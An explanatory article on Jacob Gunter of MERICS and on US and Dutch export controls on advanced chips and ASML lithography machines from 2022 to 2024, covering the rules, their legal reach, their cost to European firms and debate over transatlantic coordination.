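# Jacob Gunter on US chip export controls and Europe

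## Jacob Gunter and the US controls of October 2022

Jacob Gunter is an analyst of the Chinese economy who heads the "Economy and Industry" programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. According to his MERICS staff profile, *Jacob Gunter*, he came to the post with ten years' experience in China. He spent the last four at the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which represents European companies there, as its "Lead Pen", in effect the lead writer of its position papers. He holds a dual master's degree in Sinology and international studies from Johns Hopkins and Nanjing universities. His subjects include Chinese industrial policy, China's drive for self-reliance, and how the EU can compete with China in third markets.

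On 7 October 2022 the US government imposed export controls on sales to China of advanced chips, used chiefly for AI and supercomputers, and of the equipment for making them. Under export controls, a seller needs a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Some of the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so American rules alone could not cut off China's supply. In his work on this subject, Gunter addresses what Europe should do when Washington restricts chip technology to China and needs European firms to comply, a question European governments faced after the controls were announced. His colleagues Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi wrote the first response from MERICS.

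### Lithography and ASML

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon. The factory, called a "fab", coats the wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern, deposits new material and repeats the cycle. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), an overview published for the American Society of International Law, reports that the whole process takes up to two months and thousands of steps.

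The printing step is lithography, and the Dutch company ASML leads the world in it. ASML describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern, and the optics shrink the image onto the light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A complete chip needs 100 or more layers printed this way.

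Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and can print features of 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Chipmakers need both kinds of machine to make a leading-edge chip, because they print the most intricate layers with EUV and the rest with DUV.

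A chipmaker without EUV can still make fine features by multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern across several DUV exposures. This takes more steps, and small alignment errors add up. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* lists relief from both problems among the advantages of EUV. Hmaidi and Arcesati pointed out in *Why Europe Struggles With US Export Controls on China* (The Diplomat, December 2022) that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had used multi-patterning to make chips below 10 nanometres, though the process was very hard to scale up.

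The dispute centred on DUV machines. EUV machines were already under European export control, in line with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Dutch government had refused licences to ship them to China. DUV machines needed no such licence in 2022, and from that summer US officials lobbied the Dutch government to bar their export to China too.

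### The rules of 7 October 2022

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer be content with a lead of a couple of generations in key technologies and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, set out three stages for the rules that followed. Limits on equipment began on 7 October, limits on work by Americans on 12 October, and limits on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

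**Chips.** The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), defines an advanced chip by two measures, and a chip must meet both to fall under control. One is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips: 600 gigabytes a second or more. The other is computing power, which the bureau calculates like this:

bit length of each operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

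A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches the performance threshold, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The data-exchange threshold targets chips built to work together by the thousand in data centres. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a powerful chip for a games console stays below this second threshold. The bureau reviews licence applications for chips above both thresholds under a "presumption of denial", which in practice makes the licence requirement a ban.

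**Equipment.** Here the bureau did two different things. It put a short list of machines under control wherever in China they were going, and every entry on that list is a deposition tool, a machine that lays down thin films of metal such as cobalt or tungsten. There is no lithography machine on it. The bureau also controlled what goes into particular factories, and this was much broader. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes any of the following:

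- logic chips (processors) of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Chipmaking equipment needs a licence even if the seller doesn't know what the fab makes. Parts for Chinese companies that want to build chipmaking equipment themselves also need one. Fabs in China with owners from the United States or certain allied countries get a case-by-case review, while Chinese-owned fabs face the presumption of denial.

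"US persons", a term that covers both American individuals and companies, need a licence to ship, help to ship or service items for advanced Chinese fabs, even when the item is outside US jurisdiction. This was the part of the rules that affected European industry most immediately. An American engineer working for a Dutch company could no longer repair a Dutch machine in one of these fabs without a US licence.

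CSIS read the package as four interlocking restrictions, on chips, design software, manufacturing equipment and the components of that equipment, and argued that each would be less effective without the others. Blocking only Nvidia's sales would give Chinese chip designers a captive market, but they would have little to sell in it if they also lost access to design software and chip factories. This argument holds for the parts of the supply chain that American firms dominate, which do not include lithography.

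### How American rules reach European goods

American export law applies to an item only if it is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). Anything of US origin qualifies, wherever it is. A product made in Europe can qualify in two main ways, through its parts or through the technology behind it.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product bound for China falls under US jurisdiction if American parts that would themselves need a licence to go there make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods that share is 25%, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*. American know-how used to design or build the product does not count towards it.

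Take an imaginary Dutch lithography machine that sells for €50 million and contains American parts worth €15 million. That looks like 30%. But suppose that only €9 million worth of those parts would need a licence for China. The share that matters is then 9/50, or 18%, and the machine is outside US jurisdiction. Its maker can ship it to a Chinese 14-nanometre fab under Dutch law alone, provided that no American staff help. Now suppose that Washington adds the other €6 million worth of parts to its control list. The share jumps to 30% although nobody has touched the machine, and because it is going to an advanced fab, its maker now needs an American licence that the bureau will presumably refuse. (In October 2023 the bureau cut the threshold to zero for some lithography machines.)

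The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, regardless of the value of any American parts. An AI chip designed in Europe with no American components can still fall under the rule if its designers used American design software or if the fab that made it relies on American machines. CSIS held that every advanced fab in the world depended on American technology, which made the rule nearly impossible to avoid for high-end chips.

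The bureau did not apply the rule to everything, though. Its reach in 2022 was roughly as follows.

| Item made outside the United States | Under US jurisdiction? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chip above both thresholds, bound for China | Yes, if made with listed US technology | New foreign direct product rule for advanced computing |
| Chips or computers for a Chinese supercomputer | Yes, if made with listed US technology | New foreign direct product rule for supercomputers |
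| Other goods for 28 named Chinese organisations, mostly in supercomputing, AI and chip design | Yes, if made with listed US technology | Expanded foreign direct product rule for listed entities |
| Lithography machine for any other Chinese chipmaker, controlled US parts above 25% | Yes | De minimis rule |
| The same machine, controlled US parts at 25% or less | No | No rule covers it |

Many readers at the time got the last row wrong, and the bureau's drafting may have contributed. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau said the advanced computing provision also covered items used to make, run or repair the equipment in Chinese fabs, but the binding text lists only chips, computers, components and related technology. Hmaidi and Arcesati correctly left out chipmaking equipment, while the overview for the American Society of International Law includes it among the goods covered.

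ASML reached the same conclusion within two weeks. In its results of 19 October, ASML (2022) said the restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands, and it expected their direct effect on its 2023 shipments to be limited. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed this to ASML being "a European company with limited US technology in it", according to Bloomberg's *ASML Sees 'Fairly Limited' Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022). The chief executive, Peter Wennink, estimated the indirect effect at around 5% of the company's order backlog, as Caixin Global's *Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sees Fairly Limited Impact From US Curbs* (2022) reported. This indirect effect probably arises because a fab that cannot get American deposition tools has less use for a new lithography machine.

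Other European firms fared worse. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, at first expected the rules to affect 40% of its China sales, though later data suggested 15–20%. Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, would probably have to stop exporting them to China.

### The first response from MERICS

The Commerce Department said in its press release that it had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners". Arcesati and Hmaidi were more critical in *Industry, allies and partners face tough choices as US-China tech war escalates*, writing that the Biden administration had tried and failed to bring Brussels, The Hague, Tokyo, Taipei and Seoul on board, then went ahead alone, knowing it was alienating them. The two accounts are compatible, since the department could have consulted allies without getting their agreement.

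In their December article, Hmaidi and Arcesati reported that allies saw the unilateral controls as "strong-arm tactics". One Japanese official reportedly spoke of disregard for Japan's sovereignty, and Dutch ministers insisted that their government would deliberate for itself. Hmaidi and Arcesati attributed this reaction to a lack of trust that predated October, not to indifference to the security case, and they urged Europe to take China's military and surveillance uses of civilian AI seriously. Wennink had complained that Washington favoured American equipment makers, who kept expanding in China while US lobbying kept ASML's EUV machines out. Hmaidi and Arcesati thought the grievance was real but doubted that ASML had suffered much. A Chinese fab without EUV needs more DUV machines for the same output, so ASML had probably made up many of the lost sales.

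They were more worried about how China would respond. Beijing was preparing a 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) subsidy scheme to get Chinese fabs to buy domestic equipment. Chinese chipmakers shut out of making the most advanced chips were turning to mature chips, which are made with older processes and used in cars, machinery and appliances. European companies led that market and could lose share to subsidised competitors. China could also retaliate through its hold on rare earth elements, which the microelectronics industry needs, though it had not done so by December 2022.

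The central claim in both articles is that some of the controls would fail unless the other equipment-making countries joined in. Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International could start making the machines China needed "within months". The Dutch government could not safely act alone either, because a Dutch ban without a Japanese one would pass the business to Japanese competitors. Hmaidi and Arcesati already saw signs that Chinese buyers were switching to Japanese suppliers, whose machines contain less American technology and so were less exposed to any future extension of US rules.

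The claim "within months" is weak because they gave no evidence for it, and CSIS argued that American equipment was in many cases irreplaceable and needed the supplier's engineers on site to keep running. The two institutes agreed about the longer run. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written after the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed in January 2023 to join the controls, called Washington's decision to move first "a major diplomatic gamble" that could have backfired disastrously if those countries had filled the gap instead. Washington also had the option of extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and claiming jurisdiction over ASML's machines outright. Hmaidi and Arcesati warned that doing so would severely erode trust among the allies whose help the United States needed to enforce the rule.

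## The Netherlands and ASML under pressure, 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government has refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019, following a pressure campaign by the Trump administration, according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. It needed no new law to do this because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list. The list covers lithography machines whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which excludes immersion DUV machines because their wavelength is exactly 193. The list has a second test, based on the finest feature a machine can print, but CSIS found that its formula ignores multi-patterning and so doesn't cover these machines either. The Dutch government therefore had to write its own rule to restrict them.

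In November 2022 an American delegation visited the Netherlands to discuss the new controls, then went on to Brussels. The following week Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, whether the Netherlands was about to take a first step towards Washington on its own. Schreinemacher replied that the Netherlands would base any limit on its own judgement of its security, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the official record of question time in the lower house. Koekkoek wanted the EU to negotiate as one bloc, but Schreinemacher, who also wanted European backing, was wary of a common negotiating position because the EU might give away DUV technology to the Americans and leave the Netherlands worse off.

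She took the same position on television in January 2023, two days before Prime Minister Mark Rutte was due to meet President Biden. She said her government would not summarily accept the American rules, but that Washington had "justified worries" about the military use of advanced chips and the world's reliance on Asia for 80% of them.

Later that month the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal. Some officials told CSIS to call it an "understanding" because details were still open. The three governments published nothing about it, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. CSIS's sources confirmed that Dutch and Japanese firms would not sell China the equipment that American firms no longer could, and that both governments would restrict advanced lithography machines.

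CSIS had to infer which machines the deal covered. The Netherlands already blocked EUV exports to China, so the deal had to cover less advanced machines. The case for restricting simpler "dry" DUV machines was weaker because a Chinese company, SMEE, was already marketing its own, though they were poor. CSIS therefore concluded that the deal most likely covered immersion DUV machines. The Dutch rule that followed covered only the newer immersion models.

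### A national rule within EU law

Schreinemacher announced the rule in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list, which the EU automatically copies into its own. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so she thought this was unlikely to succeed.

The alternative was a national list. In the EU, national governments license exports under a common regulation on dual-use goods. Article 9 of that regulation lets a member state require licences for goods outside the common list, on grounds of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, other member states can then apply the same requirement. Nobody had tried this before, and Schreinemacher doubted that many countries would, since few make such equipment. The EU itself cannot impose chip controls on its members, as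 CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains, and no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. A Dutch licence requirement applies to goods that leave the Netherlands for a destination outside the EU, and it cannot cover goods made abroad with Dutch technology.

The legal basis for the rule also affected how the government could argue for it. Schreinemacher's letter gave three aims for Dutch policy: to prevent unwanted military use, to avoid long-term strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is plainly a matter of public security, and the rule's explanatory note relies on security alone.

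The Staatscourant, the official gazette, published that rule on 30 June 2023 as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. It covers lithography and some deposition tools. A DUV machine needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less and has an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in aligning a new pattern with one already printed, and it matters most in multi-patterning. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i, released in 2018, and its successors, but not older immersion machines.

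The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. Schreinemacher's successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024) that it had granted a few licences for China by February 2024. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had withdrawn part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Van Leeuwen would not say whether Washington had asked for the withdrawal.

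### The US rules of 17 October 2023

By then the United States had adopted stricter rules of its own. These rules, published on 17 October 2023, changed the test for advanced chips and, more importantly for the Netherlands, the reach of American law over lithography machines.

**Chips.** After the 2022 rules Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with them. The bureau judged that such chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the data-exchange threshold, as CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* recounts, and brought in a measure of how much computing power a chip packs into its area:

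performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Total processing performance is a slightly adjusted version of the 2022 measure of computing power. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, a data-centre chip now needs a licence for export to China, with a presumption of denial, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

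The second condition stops designers from avoiding the licence requirement by halving a chip. Nvidia's A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04, which gives a score of about 4,990. If a designer cut it in half, each half would score about 2,495, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy two. But each half would still have a density of 6.04, so it would still need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would score about 1,250 and escape the requirement, but the customer would have to connect four times as many chips. For chips just below the limits, the bureau requires the seller to notify it first.

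The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. It added immersion lithography machines to the American control list in two bands. The first covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, the same as the Dutch limit. The second covers those above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres.

For this second band, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) cut the de minimis threshold from 25% to zero for machines that will be used to make advanced chips. The imaginary Dutch machine with an 18% share of controlled American parts, which was outside US jurisdiction in 2022, would now be inside it. Rhodium Group took the rule to cover even machines with no American link. That reading is probably too strong, because de minimis is a test of American content, and the law firm Baker McKenzie read the change to mean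 that any amount of such content is enough. The disagreement makes no practical difference to ASML, because its machines use lasers that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has the same item on its own control list. When the rule came out, only Japan qualified, according to Baker McKenzie. The Netherlands didn't, because its list stopped at 1.50 nanometres. The bureau kept the 25% threshold for the better machines, which the Dutch already licensed, so the zero threshold looks designed to fill the gap in the Dutch rule.

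Washington had a technical reason to care about that gap. TSMC of Taiwan had mass-produced 7-nanometre phone chips in 2018 and 2019 without EUV, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had presumably made in a similar way. AI chips are harder to make this way because they are much larger. Rhodium Group gives the example of a wafer with 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 phone chips, 580 (97%) work, but if it holds 66 chips the size of an A100, only 46 (70%) work. Restricting older DUV machines would make advanced production slower and more expensive for China but could not prevent it, since Chinese fabs already owned many of them.

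The bureau gave European companies one concession by exempting Americans who work for firms based in closely allied countries from the ban on helping advanced Chinese fabs. An American engineer at a Dutch company, for example, no longer needed a personal licence. Critics said that the United States should have secured international agreement first. The bureau answered that it was acting "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". That explanation is doubtful, because Schreinemacher had told her parliament seven months earlier that Russia could block such adoption.

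### The NXT:1980Di and the Dutch parliament

The dispute centred on the NXT:1980Di, an immersion model one step below the NXT:2000i. Its overlay is above 1.50 nanometres, so ASML could export it under Dutch law without a licence. The overlay is also below 2.40 nanometres, which put the machine in the second American band. ASML needed no American licence until 17 November 2023. From then on, it needed one to ship a 1980Di to a Chinese fab that made 14-nanometre chips, and a Chinese-owned fab could expect the bureau to refuse the licence. ASML could still ship the machine freely to a Chinese fab that made 28-nanometre chips.

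Few customers were in the second position. Schreinemacher said it applied to six Chinese factories, according to The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023). ASML also referred to a limited number of fabs in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), and expected no material effect on its financial outlook.

MPs were more worried about the principle. On 24 October 2023 Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat, asked whether Washington could now stop a Dutch export over a single American screw. He said parliament had understood that the threshold was about 25%, that the Americans had changed the rules midway, and that a German producer might be next. Hammelburg of the liberal party D66 complained that the Americans were now going much further alone despite clear agreements with the Netherlands, and he asked for countermeasures.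 Koekkoek suspected economic motives and wanted the minister to tell Washington that it had no jurisdiction.

Schreinemacher replied mildly in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* that day. She said the Americans had informed her government only in outline, had reached a different security assessment from the Dutch one, and were free to act on it. She also said that nothing in the talks pointed to economic motives, and that American law applied because ASML used American parts and had a branch in the United States. She saw no economic coercion, so the EU's anti-coercion instrument was not available, and she would not have wanted to use it anyway. (The Next Web reported that she supported a countermeasure, but the parliamentary record contradicts this.) Asked twice whether she had objected, she said she didn't share diplomatic conversations in public.

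Part of this reply is inconsistent. If every country should make its own security assessment, the Dutch assessment should count for a machine that leaves a Dutch factory, but in this case the American one overrode it. Hammelburg's charge is harder to judge because the text of the January understanding is still secret. If the understanding set the limit at 1.50 nanometres, Washington went back on it. If it covered all immersion machines, as CSIS had inferred, the Dutch had delivered less than they promised.

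### The Hague takes over the licences

For ten months ASML dealt with two licensing systems, a Dutch one for its newer immersion machines and an American one for some sales of the older ones. An exemption in the American rule allowed the Netherlands to end this arrangement by listing the same machines itself, which it did on 6 September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same range as the American rule. ASML confirmed in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

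| When ASML ships a 1980i to China | Fab that makes mature chips | Fab that makes advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | No licence | American licence |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

*(The table assumes that controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of the machine's value.)*

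The Americans had restricted the machines in the middle column only for advanced fabs, but the Dutch list applies to them wherever they go outside the EU. The Dutch government regained control over their export and also began requiring licences for sales that had needed none the day before. The requirement also covers specially designed spare parts, software and know-how, as the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024). Chinese fabs that make only mature chips therefore came to depend on Dutch licences to keep these machines running.

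How much ASML can sell now depends on how the ministry decides individual cases. Klever insisted in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024) that the measure controls exports and does not limit them, because officials assess each application by the goods, the buyer and the intended use. A licence requirement can also work as a complete ban, as it did for EUV, but nobody seems to have expected one for the 1970i and 1980i. The ministry foresaw nine applications at first and then five a year, and a single licence can cover several shipments. ASML called the decision a "technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls* (2024). The company presumably expected The Hague to refuse roughly what Washington would have refused and to approve the rest.

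Klever said that she had acted "for our safety" because technological developments had made exports of these machines riskier, XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* reported. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China blames US 'coercion' for new Dutch export controls*. Klever's reason is plausible after SMIC's progress with DUV, but it doesn't explain why her new limit matched the American one to the second decimal. Washington chose the limit, and The Hague now decides who may buy the machines it covers. On paper, The Hague has real discretion, because the American exemption requires only that the Netherlands list the machine and sets no condition on how many licences the Dutch grant.

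## Gunter's assessment of the costs to Europe and of coordination with Washington

Gunter does not seem to have assessed the October 2022 or October 2023 rules directly in any readily available text. This section therefore infers his views on their costs and on working with Washington from a short statement from October 2023 and two publications from 2025, all on related subjects.

Gunter's colleagues did most of the commenting on the rules themselves. The 20 October 2022 issue of MERICS's newsletter, *China Essentials*, carried an item on the new American controls and quoted Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who doubted that new managers for China's state chip fund would be enough to make the industry succeed. Gunter commented in the same issue, but on China's unexplained delay in publishing its economic figures.

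Gunter made his own statement a year later, five days before the second American rule. The European Commission had just announced that it would assess the risks of four technologies, including advanced chips and AI. Besides military use and human rights, it planned to consider how "enabling and transformative" a technology is, a criterion that could justify much wider restrictions. Gunter told MERICS's *China Essentials* (2023) that multinational companies were already struggling, because Beijing wanted them to localise (to move production, research and suppliers into China) while Washington was trying to limit China's technological progress. He thought Europe should "take a more proactive stance", but he also expected the EU's own strategy and tools to complicate matters further for global companies.

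Gunter argued for a European policy and acknowledged that it would cost European companies something. In the quotation, he didn't mention ASML or the Dutch government, or say how closely Europe should follow Washington.

ASML's experience only partly supports his last point. The company had to deal with two licensing systems until the Dutch listing of September 2024 ended the overlap. This shows that a European rule can also free a company from an American one.

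### European companies between two sets of rules

Gunter's longest treatment of the effects on companies is *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry*, a study of European research and development in China that Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter published in June 2025. The German research ministry funded it as the last of three reports. The first two are based on surveys and interviews of members of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, Gunter's former employer. The third draws on further research and a two-day conference in Berlin in December 2024 with company representatives, industry associations, academics and think-tank researchers. These participants know a lot about how companies plan, but a conference can't establish how common each plan is. The percentages in the study come from other organisations' surveys.

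Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter compare Beijing's treatment of foreign companies to the classes on an aeroplane. "Business class" is for companies with a strategic technology that is well ahead of anything Chinese. Beijing offers them inducements such as full ownership, easier access to land, and subsidies. "Economy class" is for companies with less strategic products, such as consumer goods, and Beijing is content to have their jobs and tax revenue. A strategic company that loses its lead goes straight to the "cargo hold", where Beijing lets it decline or pushes it out. This can happen even while the company's product is still better, because once a Chinese product is "good enough", Beijing may tilt the market towards it so that its maker gains the sales it needs to improve. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter say this has already happened in high-speed rail, 5G equipment and electric vehicles, and that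 mature chips are on the same path.

If they are right, some of the Chinese revenue that European equipment makers could lose to export controls would have disappeared anyway. The controls may also speed up that loss, since a Chinese fab that can't count on a licence has a reason to accept a worse domestic machine. The aeroplane scheme doesn't show which effect is larger.

The two analysts treat controls mostly as a limit on where a company may make its products. A European supplier may sell many kinds of aircraft electronics to Chinese planemakers, for instance, but has to produce them in trusted countries. A growing part of the chip supply chain works like this, and the most advanced chips and equipment may also need approval for each end user. These limits make companies in these sectors reluctant to localise, as does fear of intellectual property theft and of subsidised competitors. Some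 have decided to stick to exports because of that fear alone. For such a company, the main burden is needing a licence for the sale itself, since it didn't want to make its best technology in China anyway.

Carmakers and other companies in less strategic sectors tend instead to build up self-contained Chinese branches. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's explanation is that a ban on exporting a component may stop an entire production line, while a Chinese branch can keep using the know-how it already has even if further transfers are banned. A company that expects tighter rules thus has an incentive to move research into China early, so the prospect of controls may bring in some of the technology they are meant to keep out.

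The survey figures are consistent with this picture, but neither survey isolates the effect of American export controls. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners found that 61% of respondents were investing more in innovation programmes in China and 24% were investing less. In the EU Chamber's 2024 survey, 41% reported some separation between their Chinese operations and headquarters over the previous two years. The Chamber also described the drawbacks of separation, including misunderstandings with headquarters, slower operations and, in some cases, a need to downsize or close. But companies had other reasons to separate. Chinese data rules, for example, had forced many multinationals to split off their personnel systems, as MERICS noted in the newsletter that quoted Gunter.

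### What happened to ASML's Chinese sales

The most common prediction about cost was that European equipment makers would lose revenue and then fall behind in research. *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, an article in the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael's magazine, Clingendael Spectator, reports that ASML sold €5.4 billion worth of DUV machines in 2020, including almost €4 billion worth of the advanced types. This money pays for developing the next generation of machines.

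Others were calmer, including Citi analyst Amit Harchandani, who told Fortune (2023) in January 2023 that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not "meaningfully alter ASML's long-term growth prospects". Analysts thought new chip factories in the United States could make up for some of the lost Chinese business.

For the first two years, the calmer view was right. China accounted for 15% of ASML's revenue in 2021, according to Arcesati and Hmaidi. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* put the share at 49% around the time of the Dutch licensing change in September 2024. These figures may not be strictly comparable, and the share had already reached 34% in the first quarter of 2022, before the October rules, according to Clingendael Spectator. A few very expensive machines can change a quarter's result, and China's share also rises when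 customers elsewhere order less. Still, the figures show no clear sign of a collapse in sales to China.

Much of the increase was probably stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could before October 2022, which CSIS gives as one reason why Washington didn't wait for its allies. In November 2023 Sander Tordoir, an economist at the Centre for European Reform, told the South China Morning Post that a "buying spree" of ASML machines explained the surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands (*China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, 2023). Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a modest number of them can noticeably change a country's trade figures.

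Stockpiling makes early sales figures a poor guide to the eventual cost. Suppose Chinese fabs would normally buy 10 machines a year, or 40 over four years, but they expect a ban after the first year and buy 25 at once. The manufacturer's Chinese sales rise by 150% that year and then fall to zero, so over the four years it sells 15 fewer machines than it would have without the ban. The real controls were milder, because ASML could still supply fabs that make mature chips. It may never face such a drop, but sales up to 2024 aren't enough to rule one out.

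Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter worry about a slower kind of damage, which can't be ruled out either. They argue that as Chinese companies take over the lower and middle parts of a market, European ones keep only the top, which may not bring in enough money to stay ahead. In the Asia Growth Partners survey, 95% of respondents felt high pressure from local competitors on price, but only 11% felt it on quality. The argument applies better to makers of mature chips than to ASML, whose Chinese competitor in lithography is still far behind. It also concerns the effects of Chinese industrial policy. Export controls add to the damage only to the extent that they cut revenue further or help Chinese suppliers catch up.

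The sales that earned Europe this revenue also worked against the purpose of the controls, because China still has the machines it bought early. In April 2026, *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China*, by CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, cited a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. CNAS complained that ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing it, and thought this harmed the Netherlands' own security. The controls cost ASML so little partly because they left it a great deal to sell. To address CNAS's complaint, a European government would have to accept larger losses than those of 2022 to 2024.

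The effect of Chinese retaliation is harder to estimate. MERICS described China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two raw materials for chips, as retaliation for the Dutch controls of 2023. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, judged in *The power of control* that Beijing's response to the Dutch had been "largely cautious", at least compared with its response to Washington, which included a case at the World Trade Organization. The two accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give to the raw materials. China's later controls on rare earths, which Arcesati and Gunter discussed in *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, were much more disruptive.

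### How closely to work with Washington

Gunter has argued for transatlantic coordination on Chinese overcapacity, a different problem from chip controls. He and François Chimits wrote a chapter on it for *Staying focused* (2025), a MERICS volume for the Munich Security Conference by Bartsch, Fix and colleagues. According to the editor, Bernhard Bartsch, they think that neither side can do much alone against subsidised Chinese exports, but that together the United States and the EU could in effect double the market free of these distortions. Chinese subsidies would then pay off less, and Beijing might become more willing to negotiate. The volume recommends starting where interests already converge, for example on steel, aluminium and critical raw materials, and allows for anything from loose agreements on one sector to firmer joint action.

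This does not amount to support for the chip controls. A tariff on subsidised steel protects a country's own producers even if no other government joins in, but when a government restricts exports alone, a foreign competitor, if there is one, makes the sale instead. Export controls therefore need coordination more than tariffs do. They are also harder to coordinate, because the costs fall on the countries that make the machines.

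In their chapter on technology controls in the same volume, Arcesati and Hmaidi want Washington to spell out its national security objectives and separate them from commercial ones, and they want Europe to develop a cohesive policy of its own. American rules reach so far abroad that they limit how freely Europeans can set their own terms with China. But Arcesati and Hmaidi warn that if Washington alienates Europeans, it may drive them to cooperate more with China on critical technologies. Gunter did not co-write the chapter, but his call for a more proactive Europe is compatible with it.

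Martin Chorzempa and Laura von Daniels argued early for a common European policy, in a March 2023 paper for SWP, a Berlin research institute that advises the German government and parliament. They wrote that unilateral American controls would not work and that Europe needed a robust policy of its own. They noted that even the controls on Russia, which had made it harder for the country to get parts for tanks and missiles, could "never be airtight". Buyers have fewer gaps to use when more supplier countries take part.

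Some Europeans had wanted a common position from the start. In *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* (2023), Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne in Paris recounted that when the Dutch government made its deal with Washington in January 2023, critics accused it of acting outside the EU framework, since trade policy belongs to the EU. This complaint is weaker legally than politically. EU law leaves export licences to national governments, but a small country negotiating alone has less influence on Washington than all 27 member states together.

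Schreinemacher had already given the best reply when she told her parliament that the EU might bargain away Dutch DUV technology. Most member states have no lithography industry, so they could trade that technology for something they value more. A common policy would need to compensate the country that bears most of the cost, or at least give it a decisive say. Bartsch and colleagues concede that EU institutions can do little more without the backing of national governments.

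The Centre for European Reform (2024) also favoured a single European approach, but it wanted Europe to use it to press Washington to keep the number of controlled technologies small. The Biden administration described its policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies.
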